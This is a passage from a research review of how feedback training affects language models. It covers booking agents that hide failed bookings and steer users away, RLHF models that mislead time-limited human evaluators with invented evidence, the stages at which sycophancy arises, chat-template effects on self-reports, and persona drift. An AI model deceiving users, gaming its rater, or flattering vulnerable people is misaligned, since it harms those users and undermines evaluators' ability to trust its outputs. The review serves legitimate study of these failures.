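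Their other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove conversations with harmful replies before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that a failed booking had gone through, but the model learned instead to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. This happened even though the researchers had told GPT-4o-mini that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

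The filter failed in the booking and advice settings because it missed many of the subtler attempts to steer the user. In the therapy and politics settings, it removed most of the obviously harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

When Williams and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. For the restaurant owner, it also wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". This looks like a plan to manipulate him, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it arrived at its reply, and the researchers don't draw a firm conclusion from this reasoning.

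The researchers designed these settings so that harmful behaviour would be rewarded. For example, the booking tool always fails, and users who try something harmful always have a good experience. The experiment therefore can't show how often real feedback would produce such behaviour. It also used conversations of only one or two exchanges, because training on longer ones was too unstable, so it offers little evidence about slower forms of manipulation.

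### Human evaluators with a time limit

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had real people judge the trained models. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the general method behind InstructGPT. The models had about 7 billion parameters and either answered questions about long passages or wrote computer programs. For each question, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice.

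Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with access to the passage and three minutes per question. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether they were judging a model from before or after reinforcement learning.

The training reward came from automated scoring, not from these people. Answers to the questions were scored by one of two reward models, trained either on earlier human judgments of similar arguments or on votes from Chatbot Arena. Programs earned the reward if they passed the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple inputs.

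| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, earlier human judgments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

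Approval rose in all three cases, but the models hardly became more accurate. In the first case, the evaluators did worse than chance after the model was trained. They made at least as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer on the programs.

According to the evaluators' comments, the trained question-answering model supported wrong answers with invented evidence that was more convincing and arguments that were more consistent. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators thought of. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

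In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the original study's code. That study had looked like good evidence that ordinary training on human preferences makes models misleading. The three still accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. Carroll had also worked on the experiments with simulated thumbs-up ratings.

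The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the software cut them to fewer than 500 during training. GPT-4o classified 86 to 88% of the shortened passages as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the passage, so it could reward a convincing argument but had no good way to tell whether the argument was correct. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

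They then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the new model but removed the full passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains most of the difference.

Chandna and colleagues tested only the version with the Chatbot Arena reward and did not repeat the human study. They found that the software had cut short roughly a third of the programming problems. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which might partly explain why the programs became so dense and hard to read.

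Wen and colleagues responded that they limited information by design, because real raters often can't check everything either. That is a fair defence of using a reward model that wasn't given the source, although the original paper doesn't mention this choice. Asking a model questions about a story while withholding the part that contains the answer is much harder to defend, because the model then can't earn a higher reward by being right more often, only by being more persuasive.

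### Whether simulated users and small models exaggerate the effect

These experiments may not show how leading assistants would behave with real customers, because they used GPT-4o-mini to simulate the customers and trained Llama-3-8B, a weaker model. A simulated user may reward flattery or invented details that a real person would dislike. A weak model may also mislead people because it can't do the task, while a stronger one could earn the same reward honestly. The corrected experiment by Chandna and colleagues gives this second point some support, since their model became much more accurate once it had the information it needed.

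Size alone doesn't remove the problem. Williams and colleagues found similar harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Those models are small and old by current standards, but in the study's settings, even a more capable model would have no honest way to earn a better rating from a user who wants to hear that gambling is a good idea.

El and Zou partly checked their simulated users against real people. They showed people pairs of product descriptions and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People preferred the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the share it had won in the simulation. This confirms that the trained model was better at selling to people, but not that people would keep rewarding false claims after finding out about them. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could know the facts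 and penalize made-up claims.

The study by Wen and colleagues provides evidence from human evaluators, which the simulations can't. The evaluators had the full passage, which the reward model lacked, but the trained model's wrong answers still convinced them far more often than the untrained model's did. Training against a judge that couldn't check the arguments therefore produced arguments that also persuaded people who had the means to check them, at least within three minutes. The flaws in the training code don't invalidate this result, but they make it weak evidence about what ordinary training does by default.

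In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, it also increased four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues, then checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Post-training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also systematically reduced factual accuracy. Persuading people is different from winning their approval, but the result is close to what Evans and colleagues had predicted.

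Much less human evidence supports the finding that models can single out susceptible users. A model normally has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Users reveal a great deal about themselves, which makes targeting possible, but experiments with paid raters could miss it. Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm had occurred on some of the few platforms known to optimise for user feedback, including Chai. These few cases can't establish that the optimisation was responsible, and such apps may also attract more vulnerable people. A direct test would require repeatedly retraining a chatbot on real users' ratings while some of those users received harmful advice. Williams and colleagues decided against this, partly for ethical reasons.

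## Sycophancy measured from base model to released assistant

El and Zou started from instruct models, as did Williams and colleagues. Their experiments show that training on people's reactions can add sycophancy, but they don't show where the sycophancy of ordinary assistants comes from. If a base model already tends to agree with whoever is asking, a company could stop rewarding approval and still end up with a sycophantic assistant.

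Early measurements of base models contradicted each other. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic wrote prompts in which fictional users described themselves and then asked for the model's opinion on politics, philosophy or language research. Large pretrained models tended to agree with the user, and reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in base versions of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters or more, and instruction tuning increased it. That same year, nostalgebraist asked OpenAI's base models Perez's questions about language research, and they agreed with the user only about half the time, the rate expected from guessing. Two later instruction-tuned models agreed more than 90% of the time.

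Anthropic may not have tested a plain base model. At the time, it sometimes began reinforcement learning from a model that had been context-distilled on the HHH prompt, in which the assistant is always polite and accommodating.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues returned to the question in October 2026 in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages, where a lineage is the path from a base model to one released assistant. The lineages were OLMo-2, Llama-3.1, Tülu 3 (which also starts from the Llama-3.1 base model), Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The test questions came from four multiple-choice sets, including TruthfulQA and MMLU.

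### Measuring the lead and the push

Yao and colleagues asked each question once on its own and once with a sentence in front of it, such as "I think the answer is B". Both times, they read the probabilities that the model gave to the answer letters. Let a be the model's own answer to the plain question, x the option that the added sentence names, p₀ the probabilities for the plain question and p the probabilities with the sentence. Then

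gap₀ = log p₀(a) − log p₀(x)

gap = log p(a) − log p(x)

push = gap₀ − gap

The first gap, gap₀, is the lead of the model's answer over the suggested answer, x, and measures how strongly the model favors its answer. The push is how much the sentence reduces that lead. A flip happens when x becomes the model's most probable answer, which requires a push at least as large as gap₀.

A model can therefore be easier to influence and still change its answer less often. Suppose a user suggests that air is mostly oxygen, and two models both start with the correct answer, nitrogen. The numbers are invented:

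| | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen and oxygen before the suggestion | 60% and 30% | 98% and 1% |
| Gap before | 0.7 | 4.6 |
| Push | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Gap after | −0.3 | 1.6 |
| Answer after | Oxygen | Nitrogen |

The suggestion has three times as much effect on the assistant as on the base model, but only the base model changes its answer. Counting changed answers would therefore make the assistant look less sycophantic.

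The real models differed in much the same way. Post-training made the typical lead about two to twenty times larger, depending on the lineage and the question set. Accuracy rose by at most 17 percentage points, so the assistants were often overconfident. Using a bigger base model did not increase the lead much, and Llama-3.1's 70-billion-parameter base model had smaller leads than its 8-billion-parameter instruct version.

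Within a single model, the same sentence had about as strong an effect on answers with large leads as on those with small leads, to within a factor of two or three. The leads varied much more, so whether an answer flipped depended mostly on its lead. To compare models fairly, Yao and colleagues sorted the questions each model had answered correctly into fifths by lead size.

### Claims placed before the question

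Some of the added sentences attributed the claim to a user who was unsure, confident or insistent. Others attributed it to a professor who specialises in the topic, or to a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Every base model already moved further toward the professor's claim than toward the stranger's.

Yao and colleagues compared ten pairs of sentences in every lineage and on every question set, for a total of 200 cases. In 196, the sentence that swayed the base model more also swayed the released assistant more. These ten pairs are the ones the paper's argument relies on, and the finer ranking changed during post-training. Still, the result is good evidence that assistants inherit the broad ranking of sources from pretraining.

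Much of the push did not depend on who was speaking. Mentioning an option without endorsing it ("One of the listed options is B") had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. In the base models, the unreliable stranger had about the same effect as this mention, and the professor and the user each added only about 1 to the push. Post-training raised these differences to between 2 and 4 in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left them roughly unchanged in the Llama-3.1 lineage.

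Whether this counts as sycophancy is debatable. Experts' answers in real documents are usually right, so a model that predicts text well should give them some weight. But an insistent user shifted the models' answers more than the professor did, even though insistence is not evidence. Larger base models gave the professor more weight relative to a user who simply stated an opinion, and the biggest Qwen2.5 base model shifted more for the professor than for that user.

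### Objections after the answer

Yao and colleagues also let the model answer first and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." This gives the model no reason to change its answer and no alternative. In a separate test, the user replied "I think the answer is B", naming a wrong option. They couldn't use OLMo-2's base model here, because it stopped answering with a letter. These are the results on MMLU for correct first answers:

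| The user's reply | Base models | Released assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Bare objection, loosest fifth of answers | 20% or fewer given up, except by Qwen2.5 | More than half given up, and nearly all by Llama-3.1 |
| Bare objection, firmest fifth | Almost none given up | 6 to 52% given up |
| Wrong option named, firmest fifth | Mistral never switched, and Llama-3.1 switched about half the time | OLMo-2, Llama-3.1 and Mistral switched on all or nearly all, and Qwen2.5 on about a quarter |

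The base models gave up few answers after a bare objection, but every post-trained checkpoint gave up more than its base model when the objection was equally firm. The increase was already present after supervised fine-tuning. In the Tülu 3 lineage, the fine-tuned checkpoint gave up the most answers, and preference optimisation then reduced the number somewhat. In OLMo-2, each further stage of training increased it.

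Qwen2.5 was an exception both as a base model and as a released assistant. The base model abandoned more than 20% of its answers in the two least confident fifths, though it kept its confident ones. The instruct version was the only released assistant whose response to a named alternative still depended strongly on its initial confidence. On its most confident answers, it resisted the user more than the base model did. Post-training evidently doesn't have to produce a model that gives in whenever the user disagrees.

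A base model may also keep its answer because text often repeats itself. Once "C" has followed "Answer:", it is likely to follow it again. Llama-3.1's base model fits this explanation, since it switched answers much more often when the user's message supplied another letter to copy. If this is right, the base models held steady mainly because they didn't treat the objection as pressure.

The chat template could also have affected the comparison, so Yao and colleagues ran every checkpoint with and without it. The template neither created nor removed the effect of a claim. For most base models it changed the typical lead by less than 0.5, and it never changed a push by more than 1.3. The instruct models still responded to suggestions without the template. But this control mainly covers claims placed before the question. Every model used the template in the conversations, so we know the template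 alone doesn't make a base model cave in, but not whether an assistant would cave in without it.

Most of these results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and all of them come from single-letter answers. Yao and colleagues tested some models with up to 72 billion parameters on MMLU, where post-training still made them much firmer and claims had about as strong an effect. The conversations had only two turns. A model that reasons before it answers might defend a correct answer better, or its reasoning might lead it to abandon one.

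### Studies that place the origin elsewhere

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* that post-training is largely responsible for these biases, even when the misleading cue comes before the answer. They used seven kinds of cue, including a suggested answer, an irrelevant fact and a fake earlier reply by the assistant. In four of five model families, the base model switched to the wrong answer only 0.2 to 4% as often as its instruct version. Llama-3.1's base model switched 11 times and its instruct version about 5,950 times. In OLMo-2, the share of known answers that the cues changed rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning.

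Yao and colleagues write that the two studies are compatible because Gupta and colleagues counted changed answers and didn't measure the push. This explanation is not fully convincing, because Yao and colleagues also counted changed answers and got the opposite result from Gupta and colleagues. After a claim in the prompt, firmer assistants changed fewer answers than their base models did. The prompts may explain the difference. Yao and colleagues ended each one with "Answer:", which makes a letter the natural continuation even for a base model, and they added a single sentence, while Gupta and colleagues used a wider range of cues.

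The studies agree more on what happens inside the models. Gupta and colleagues could partly predict which suggested answers the instruct versions would accept from the base models' internal activations, but could predict almost nothing about the other cues. So base models do seem to register a direct claim about the answer, as Yao and colleagues found.

Qwen2.5 was the exception here as well. The base model switched 5,580 times and the instruct version about 3,680 times. Qwen2.5's developers had used earlier instruct models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause but couldn't test it.

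*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, by Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), reports an even earlier origin. They had checkpoints of Olmo 3 write about a character who was either sycophantic or the opposite, and took the average difference between the model's activations in the two cases. Adding this difference to the activations made the model write more sycophantic text. A difference extracted after only 0.22% of pretraining still had this effect on the finished assistant.

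This shows that the model learns to represent sycophancy early, not that it is sycophantic by default. A model trained on text about flatterers needs some way to write like one, and the same method also produced directions for evil and humour. The result fits the theory that post-training selects a character from those the base model can already write, but it doesn't show whether post-training makes the assistant more sycophantic.

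Yao and colleagues probably misread *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026), which would explain one apparent conflict. They cite it as showing that small base models give up about half their correct answers under a bare challenge (40.7% for Gemma-3-4B and 51.7% for Llama-3.2-3B). But the paper uses "base" for a model whose activations the researchers have not altered. Its Gemma replies include "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies", which sounds much more like an instruct model.

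### The same models on different tests

Two other studies followed the released checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, challenged correct answers to 1,000 MMLU questions, sometimes naming a wrong option. They didn't test base models. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three tests and included the base models. In the first, a GPT model wrote increasingly forceful rebuttals to correct answers about mathematics and medicine. The second asked for opinions, much as Perez and colleagues had, so 50% would be neutral. The third measured whether personal advice was too validating or indirect. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic replies:

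| Test | Model | Base | After example replies | After preference pairs | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge that names no answer (Blank and colleagues) | Olmo 3 | – | 12.5 | 31.6 | 33.0 |
| | Tülu 3 | – | 11.4 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Challenge that names a wrong answer (Blank and colleagues) | Olmo 3 | – | 97.5 | 96.7 | 94.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | – | 71.4 | 61.2 | 65.7 |
| Forceful rebuttals (Yang and colleagues) | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
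| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions (Yang and colleagues) | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Personal advice (Yang and colleagues) | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The stage at which sycophancy seems to begin depends heavily on the test. Preference training more than doubled Olmo 3's rate in the first row, but when the user named a wrong answer, the rate was already close to 100% before that stage. On opinions, the base models already leaned towards the user, which supports Perez and colleagues. On personal advice, the large increase came from training on example replies.

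The high rates for base models under forceful rebuttals seem to contradict Yao and colleagues, but many of these rebuttals contained arguments, and giving in to an argument is different from giving in to "Are you sure?" Base models may also change their answers without any pushback. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that near the end of its main pretraining run, Olmo 3 dropped its earlier verdict 46% of the time even after a neutral remark. Researchers who don't include a neutral message for comparison will count this wavering as sycophancy.

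Yang and colleagues also tested SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. Across the three families and three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. They conclude that developers' choice of training data matters more than users' preferences, but acknowledge that some of the sycophancy in the example replies could have come from the preference training of the assistants that wrote them.

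### Preference pairs that contain no flattery

Blank and colleagues traced most of the increase in Olmo 3's sycophancy to one set of preference pairs. Its developers had made these pairs without a judge, always labelling Qwen3 32B's reply as better than Qwen3 0.6B's. When challenged, the larger Qwen model gave up 13.6% of its correct answers and the smaller one 0.6%. Training on these pairs alone raised Olmo 3's rate of giving up correct answers to more than a third. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%.

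The pairs contain hardly any conversations in which a user disputes a fact. Only 10,000 of the 260,000 pairs in Olmo 3's full preference set have several turns, and a scan of those found 11 such cases. In all 11, both replies went along with the user. The preferred replies also didn't agree with users more often in general than the rejected ones. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was preferred just 10.6% of the time. So a reward for agreement, the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues analyse, can't easily explain this increase.

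Blank and colleagues think the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible made no real difference. The contrast that DPO trains on apparently included the larger model's greater tendency to back down. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone produced less than half the increase.

But the small Qwen model abandoned 59% of its answers when the user named a wrong option, so it may have held steady under a bare challenge only because it tended to repeat itself.

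The choice of pairs also explains why Tülu 3 behaved differently. Its original preference data lowered its sycophancy rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the requests but took the replies from the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27.0%. These results also cast doubt on one of Yang and colleagues' methods, scoring individual training examples for signs of sycophancy, because examples that look neutral on their own can together produce it.

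### Instruction data before post-training

Huang and Cai tested 741 checkpoints, most of them from pretraining, across 30 model lineages. They asked whether an action, such as baking peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, was wrong or acceptable. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves so that every checkpoint started from the same position, then had the user state the opposite opinion. They measured the effect as how often the model changed its verdict after this disagreement, minus how often it did so after a neutral remark.

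In Olmo 3, the opposing opinion at first raised the chance of a changed verdict by 24 percentage points. The developers began including instruction data at the start of midtraining, and within 2,000 steps the effect had grown to 59 points. The base model they later released was therefore already prone to changing its verdict. Apertus, a Swiss model, showed a weak effect until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 10 to 27 points. K2-Horizon was already changing its verdicts in response to the opposing opinion at the first available checkpoint.

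This makes it harder to say that capitulation begins in post-training. Instruction data seems to be one cause, but it can't be the only one, because Apertus had some instruction-style text in its pretraining data and still changed little. The moral questions also had only two answers, so objecting to one implied the other. Yao and colleagues' base models also kept their answers less often on a question set with two options.

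Across the lineages, later training typically raised or lowered the overall effect by about 11 points, but it had a much greater influence on which questions the model gave in on. Huang and Cai tried to predict those questions for released assistants from earlier checkpoints, after allowing for how the checkpoints answered without pressure. The assistant's own checkpoint from after preference training removed 85 to 98% of the remaining prediction error for stated opinions. The base model removed at most 15%, and the best other assistant trained from the same base model removed at most 44%. A developer who tests only the base model, or another company's assistant built on it, could therefore get the overall rate roughly right but miss most of the questions its own assistant is likely to give in on.

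## What changes when the chat template is removed

In tests by Yao and colleagues, the chat template made little difference to how far a suggested answer swayed a model, but it makes a large difference to what models write about themselves. Maczan gave prompts such as "What does it feel like to be you?" to eight base models and their instruct versions, all with 1 to 9 billion parameters. He ran the base models on plain text, and the instruct models both on plain text and with their templates.

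### Disclaimers and claims of feeling

Each model answered ten prompts about itself ten times in each format. Claude Opus 4.8 checked every answer for a disclaimer, such as "I'm just a language model", and for a claim of feeling, such as "I find joy in". It also scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how much the model referred to itself.

| | Base weights, plain text | Instruct weights, plain text | Instruct weights, chat template |
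|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claims of feeling | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |
| Self-reference score | 0.72 | 1.27 | 1.90 |

The change in weights made both disclaimers and claims of feeling about three times as common, probably because the tuned models wrote more about themselves in general. In all eight instruct models, the template then made disclaimers even more common and almost eliminated claims of feeling. On the same plain text, the base models claimed to have feelings less often than the tuned ones, so post-training did not teach them to stop making claims they had previously made freely.

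When asked inside its chat template what it feels like to be itself, Gemma 2 9B answered that, as a large language model, it has no feelings. Without the template, it wrote of "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me", but about half of its answers to such questions without the template still contained a disclaimer.

The template also makes models talk about themselves without being asked. When the prompt was something like "There is no user request. Generate.", the self-reference score was 0.09 in plain text and 0.63 with the template. On factual questions, such as how a combustion engine works, the score was close to zero in every condition.

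Maczan didn't run the base models inside the template, so the results show only how the template affects post-trained models.

### Bringing the disclaimers back

Maczan also looked for the disclaimers in the activations of three instruct models. Much as Moskvoretskii and colleagues had done for sycophancy, he took the average difference between the activations with and without a disclaimer, here at a middle layer, and added this direction, v, at every token the model generated:

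h′ = h + 2v

Here h is the original activation and h′ the new one. These are the percentages of answers with a disclaimer:

| Model | Plain text | Plain text, v added | Template | Template, v added | Template, v subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 50 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 53 | 52 | 70 | 25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52 | 75 | 75 | 90 | 65 |

With the direction added, all three models disclaimed at least as often in plain text as they normally did with the template. The template may well work partly by moving the activations this way, but Maczan did not trace how the template works, and two different causes can produce the same rate of disclaimers. The strength also has to be about right. Adding v once instead of twice hardly changed anything, adding it three times broke 15% of the answers, and adding it six times broke all of them.

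As a control, Maczan added a random direction of the same length. This had little effect on Llama and Gemma, but it lowered Qwen's disclaimer rate by 25 percentage points, and he has no explanation for this. Subtracting the disclaimer direction lowered Qwen's rate by only 10 points, so the 10-point drop is not evidence that the direction is specific to disclaimers. Adding the disclaimer direction raised the rate by 30 points, which is better evidence because adding the random direction lowered it.

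*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* gives some reason to expect such trouble. In a smaller Qwen model, random pushes reduced the variety of the vocabulary by about a third, so they are not a neutral comparison. The study also shows that amplifying a feature can have a different effect from the one its normal activity suggests. It tested a feature that looked like a disclaimer feature because it was most active in text like "I don't have personal thoughts". Amplifying it reduced the rate of disclaimers from 87.5% to 34.4%, and the model began to "ponder on the nature of thought" instead, though most of this text was repetitive.

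Maczan also compared the average activations in the three conditions. On a line from the base model (0%) to the instruct model with its template (100%), the instruct model without its template averaged 38%, and it fell between the two ends in all eight pairs. This fits the idea that the assistant comes partly from the weights and partly from the template. But the line includes every difference between the conditions, not just the disclaimers, so the figure doesn't mean that 38% of the assistant's character is in the weights.

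### Why neither voice is evidence of experience

The same weights can produce answers that deny having feelings or answers that claim to have them, depending on a few formatting tokens, so these answers can't simply be reports of a fixed fact about the weights.

Without the chat template, a model loses the main sign that an AI assistant should speak next. The question could now come from an interview with a person, a poem or a story about a machine, and a description of feelings is a plausible continuation in all of these. Such a description therefore does not show that the template was suppressing an honest report of experience. Maczan's steering results also count against that interpretation. When Maczan reduced the disclaimers by steering, claims of feeling mostly did not become more common. The directions for the two voices were also not opposites, so a model can have less of one without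 having more of the other.

The disclaimers are no better as evidence. Instruct models disclaim far more often than base models, so they evidently learned to do it in post-training, and they could have learned it even if the disclaimers were false. Maczan takes no position on whether models have experiences, and his results are compatible with either answer. But the results do mean that studies of models' self-reports have to take the template into account.

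### Chat tokens in a base model

*Steering grids* ran the reverse test by putting the small Qwen3 base model inside the chat template, and the model produced gibberish. A model represents each token as a list of numbers that it learns in training. If a template marker never occurs in pretraining, its numbers stay more or less arbitrary.

The study therefore had to compare the base model on plain text with the instruct model in its template. The word "philosophy" appeared in less than 9% of the base model's answers to introspective questions and 34% of the instruct model's. The study acknowledges that either the weights or the template could have caused this increase.

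Some base models would not fail this way. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, writes that it trained the chat markers in Qwen3.5-9B-Base so that developers could fine-tune the model more efficiently with the official template. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a Japanese model whose pretraining data included questions and answers and the separator token from its chat template, which gave the base model some ability to chat.

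Other base models answer questions without a template. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Qwen2.5 base models answered 100% of questions without a template and did worse with one. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate without a template, and the paper calls it "nearly pure" for that reason. Putting a base model in a template could produce gibberish or a decent answer, so a researcher who does this needs to know what the developer included in pretraining.

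Plain text may also be the fairer format for comparing models. *LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tried to identify which of 305 models were related by comparing their outputs. Dropping the template from instruct models raised accuracy by about 1 to 3 points, but this is only weak support because accuracy varied by more than that between repeated runs.

### A user's turn without a user

In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-Instruct only the markers that open a user's turn. A user's request normally comes next, so the model wrote one. The researchers then put that request into the complete template and had the same model answer it.

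They collected 4 million requests this way, along with the answers. In the set from the larger model, over half of the requests were for information, and others were for things such as creative writing, advice or mathematics. The base version of Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on such data, beat the official instruct version on AlpacaEval 2, even though the official version had been trained on over 10 million examples.

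Xu and colleagues found that models could write good requests even when users' messages had not counted towards the training signal. They suspected that the models had somehow memorised what requests look like.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Extracting alignment data in open models* using OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They generated a million samples from the marker that opens a user turn and searched the post-training data for the closest match to each. Many samples were near copies. In one, the model reproduced an arithmetic problem and its solution, changing only some of the multiple-choice options. The two texts had a similarity of 0.70 when compared by characters, too low to count as memorised by the usual standard, but 0.99 when compared by meaning. Barbero and colleagues estimate that comparing characters misses at least nine in ten such cases.

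This confirms that models can recite the requests they were trained on, but it doesn't explain how they learn them if the requests don't count towards the training loss. Models may learn them partly from instruction data used before post-training, when every token normally counts.

So an instruct model can write both sides of a conversation, and the markers indicate whose turn comes next. But the two roles are not completely separate. When Xu and colleagues generated longer conversations, the 8-billion-parameter model sometimes stopped writing as the user, and they had to add a system prompt to keep it in the role. In an example from Barbero and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct began the user's turn by working through a mathematics problem, in text that included "Hmm, let me think."

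### Locating the default persona

If the markers make a model continue as a particular character, that character should be recognisable in the activations. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for it in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote system prompts for 275 roles, such as consultant, pirate and ghost, and asked each model 240 questions in each role. They kept only the answers in which the model played the role, then averaged the activations for each role and for the model's ordinary answers.

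They then looked for the directions along which the roles differ most. In all three models, the main one ran from characters like bards and ghosts to roles like reviewer and consultant. The default Assistant was very close to the consultant end, but near the middle on the other directions. The Assistant Axis is a simpler version of this direction:

v = average activation as the default Assistant − average activation over all the roles

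Moving a model away from the Assistant along this axis made it more likely to adopt another identity. When prompted to act as a debugger, Qwen normally still gave its name as Qwen, but after this shift it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. Larger shifts made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style, similar to what Gemma wrote about a river of data without the template. However, Maczan's results suggest that one axis doesn't capture everything, since disclaimers and claims of feeling had separate directions.

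The character is also less distinct in some languages. According to *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), the assistant direction in languages with plenty of training data closely resembles the English one (a similarity of 0.92, where 1 means identical). In languages with little data, the similarity is 0.71 and the direction is about half as long.

### The axis in base models

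Lu and colleagues checked in two ways whether the axis exists before post-training. First, they ran Gemma's base model over the role-play answers the instruct model had written. The main directions were nearly identical to the instruct model's. This shows that a base model distinguishes these characters when it reads them, but not which of them it would write by default.

In the second test, Lu and colleagues took the axis from instruct models and added it to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B as they completed phrases like "My job is to". The base models then wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people, and less often about a religious or spiritual purpose. When they described themselves, they used more words like "friendly" and "kind". Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant came mainly from helpful human characters in the pretraining data,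 and that post-training added other traits, such as being an AI. This is good evidence for the theory that post-training selects and refines a character, though the tests cover only two base models.

### When conversations drift

Lu and colleagues tested how well models stay in character by having other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The Assistant stayed within its normal range when discussing coding or writing, but drifted out of it when users talked about emotional problems or pressed it about its own nature, for example by asking what the air tastes like "when the tokens run out".

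The latest user message predicted the model's position on the axis quite well (explaining 53 to 77% of the variation), but it hardly predicted how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Drift therefore seems to depend more on the latest message than on slow accumulation, and a practical question could bring the Assistant back. In one conversation, Qwen first played an information broker who helped with insider trading. After several requests for ordinary explanations, it returned to the Assistant's range and refused to help with a fake passport about half the time.

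Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps a model in character may hold only for fairly short chats. *ContextEcho* (2026) found drift across 23 models from ten organisations when they worked as agents through long coding sessions. Some models drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Shortening the record of the session did not reliably restore the original persona.

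*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) examined the components of this change in Gemma-3-4B. When the model played an assigned role, such as a teacher or a dog, it kept many of the features active in the default Assistant. Characters in stories it wrote lacked this shared set of features. Both role-play and stories activated what the researchers call an immersive mode, which sometimes also appeared in the default Assistant when a user expressed strong emotions. Gemma entered this mode immediately, while a Llama model entered it gradually over several turns.

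Moving away from the Assistant doesn't by itself make a model harmful. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from it, but the demon answers more harmful requests. Still, models near the Assistant's end of the axis very rarely gave harmful answers, and some conversations that drifted away from it went badly. In one, a simulated user believed that he was awakening Qwen and mentioned that his family was worried. Qwen replied that he was "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

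Lu and colleagues tried to prevent this with a method they call activation capping:

h′ = h − v · min( ⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0 )

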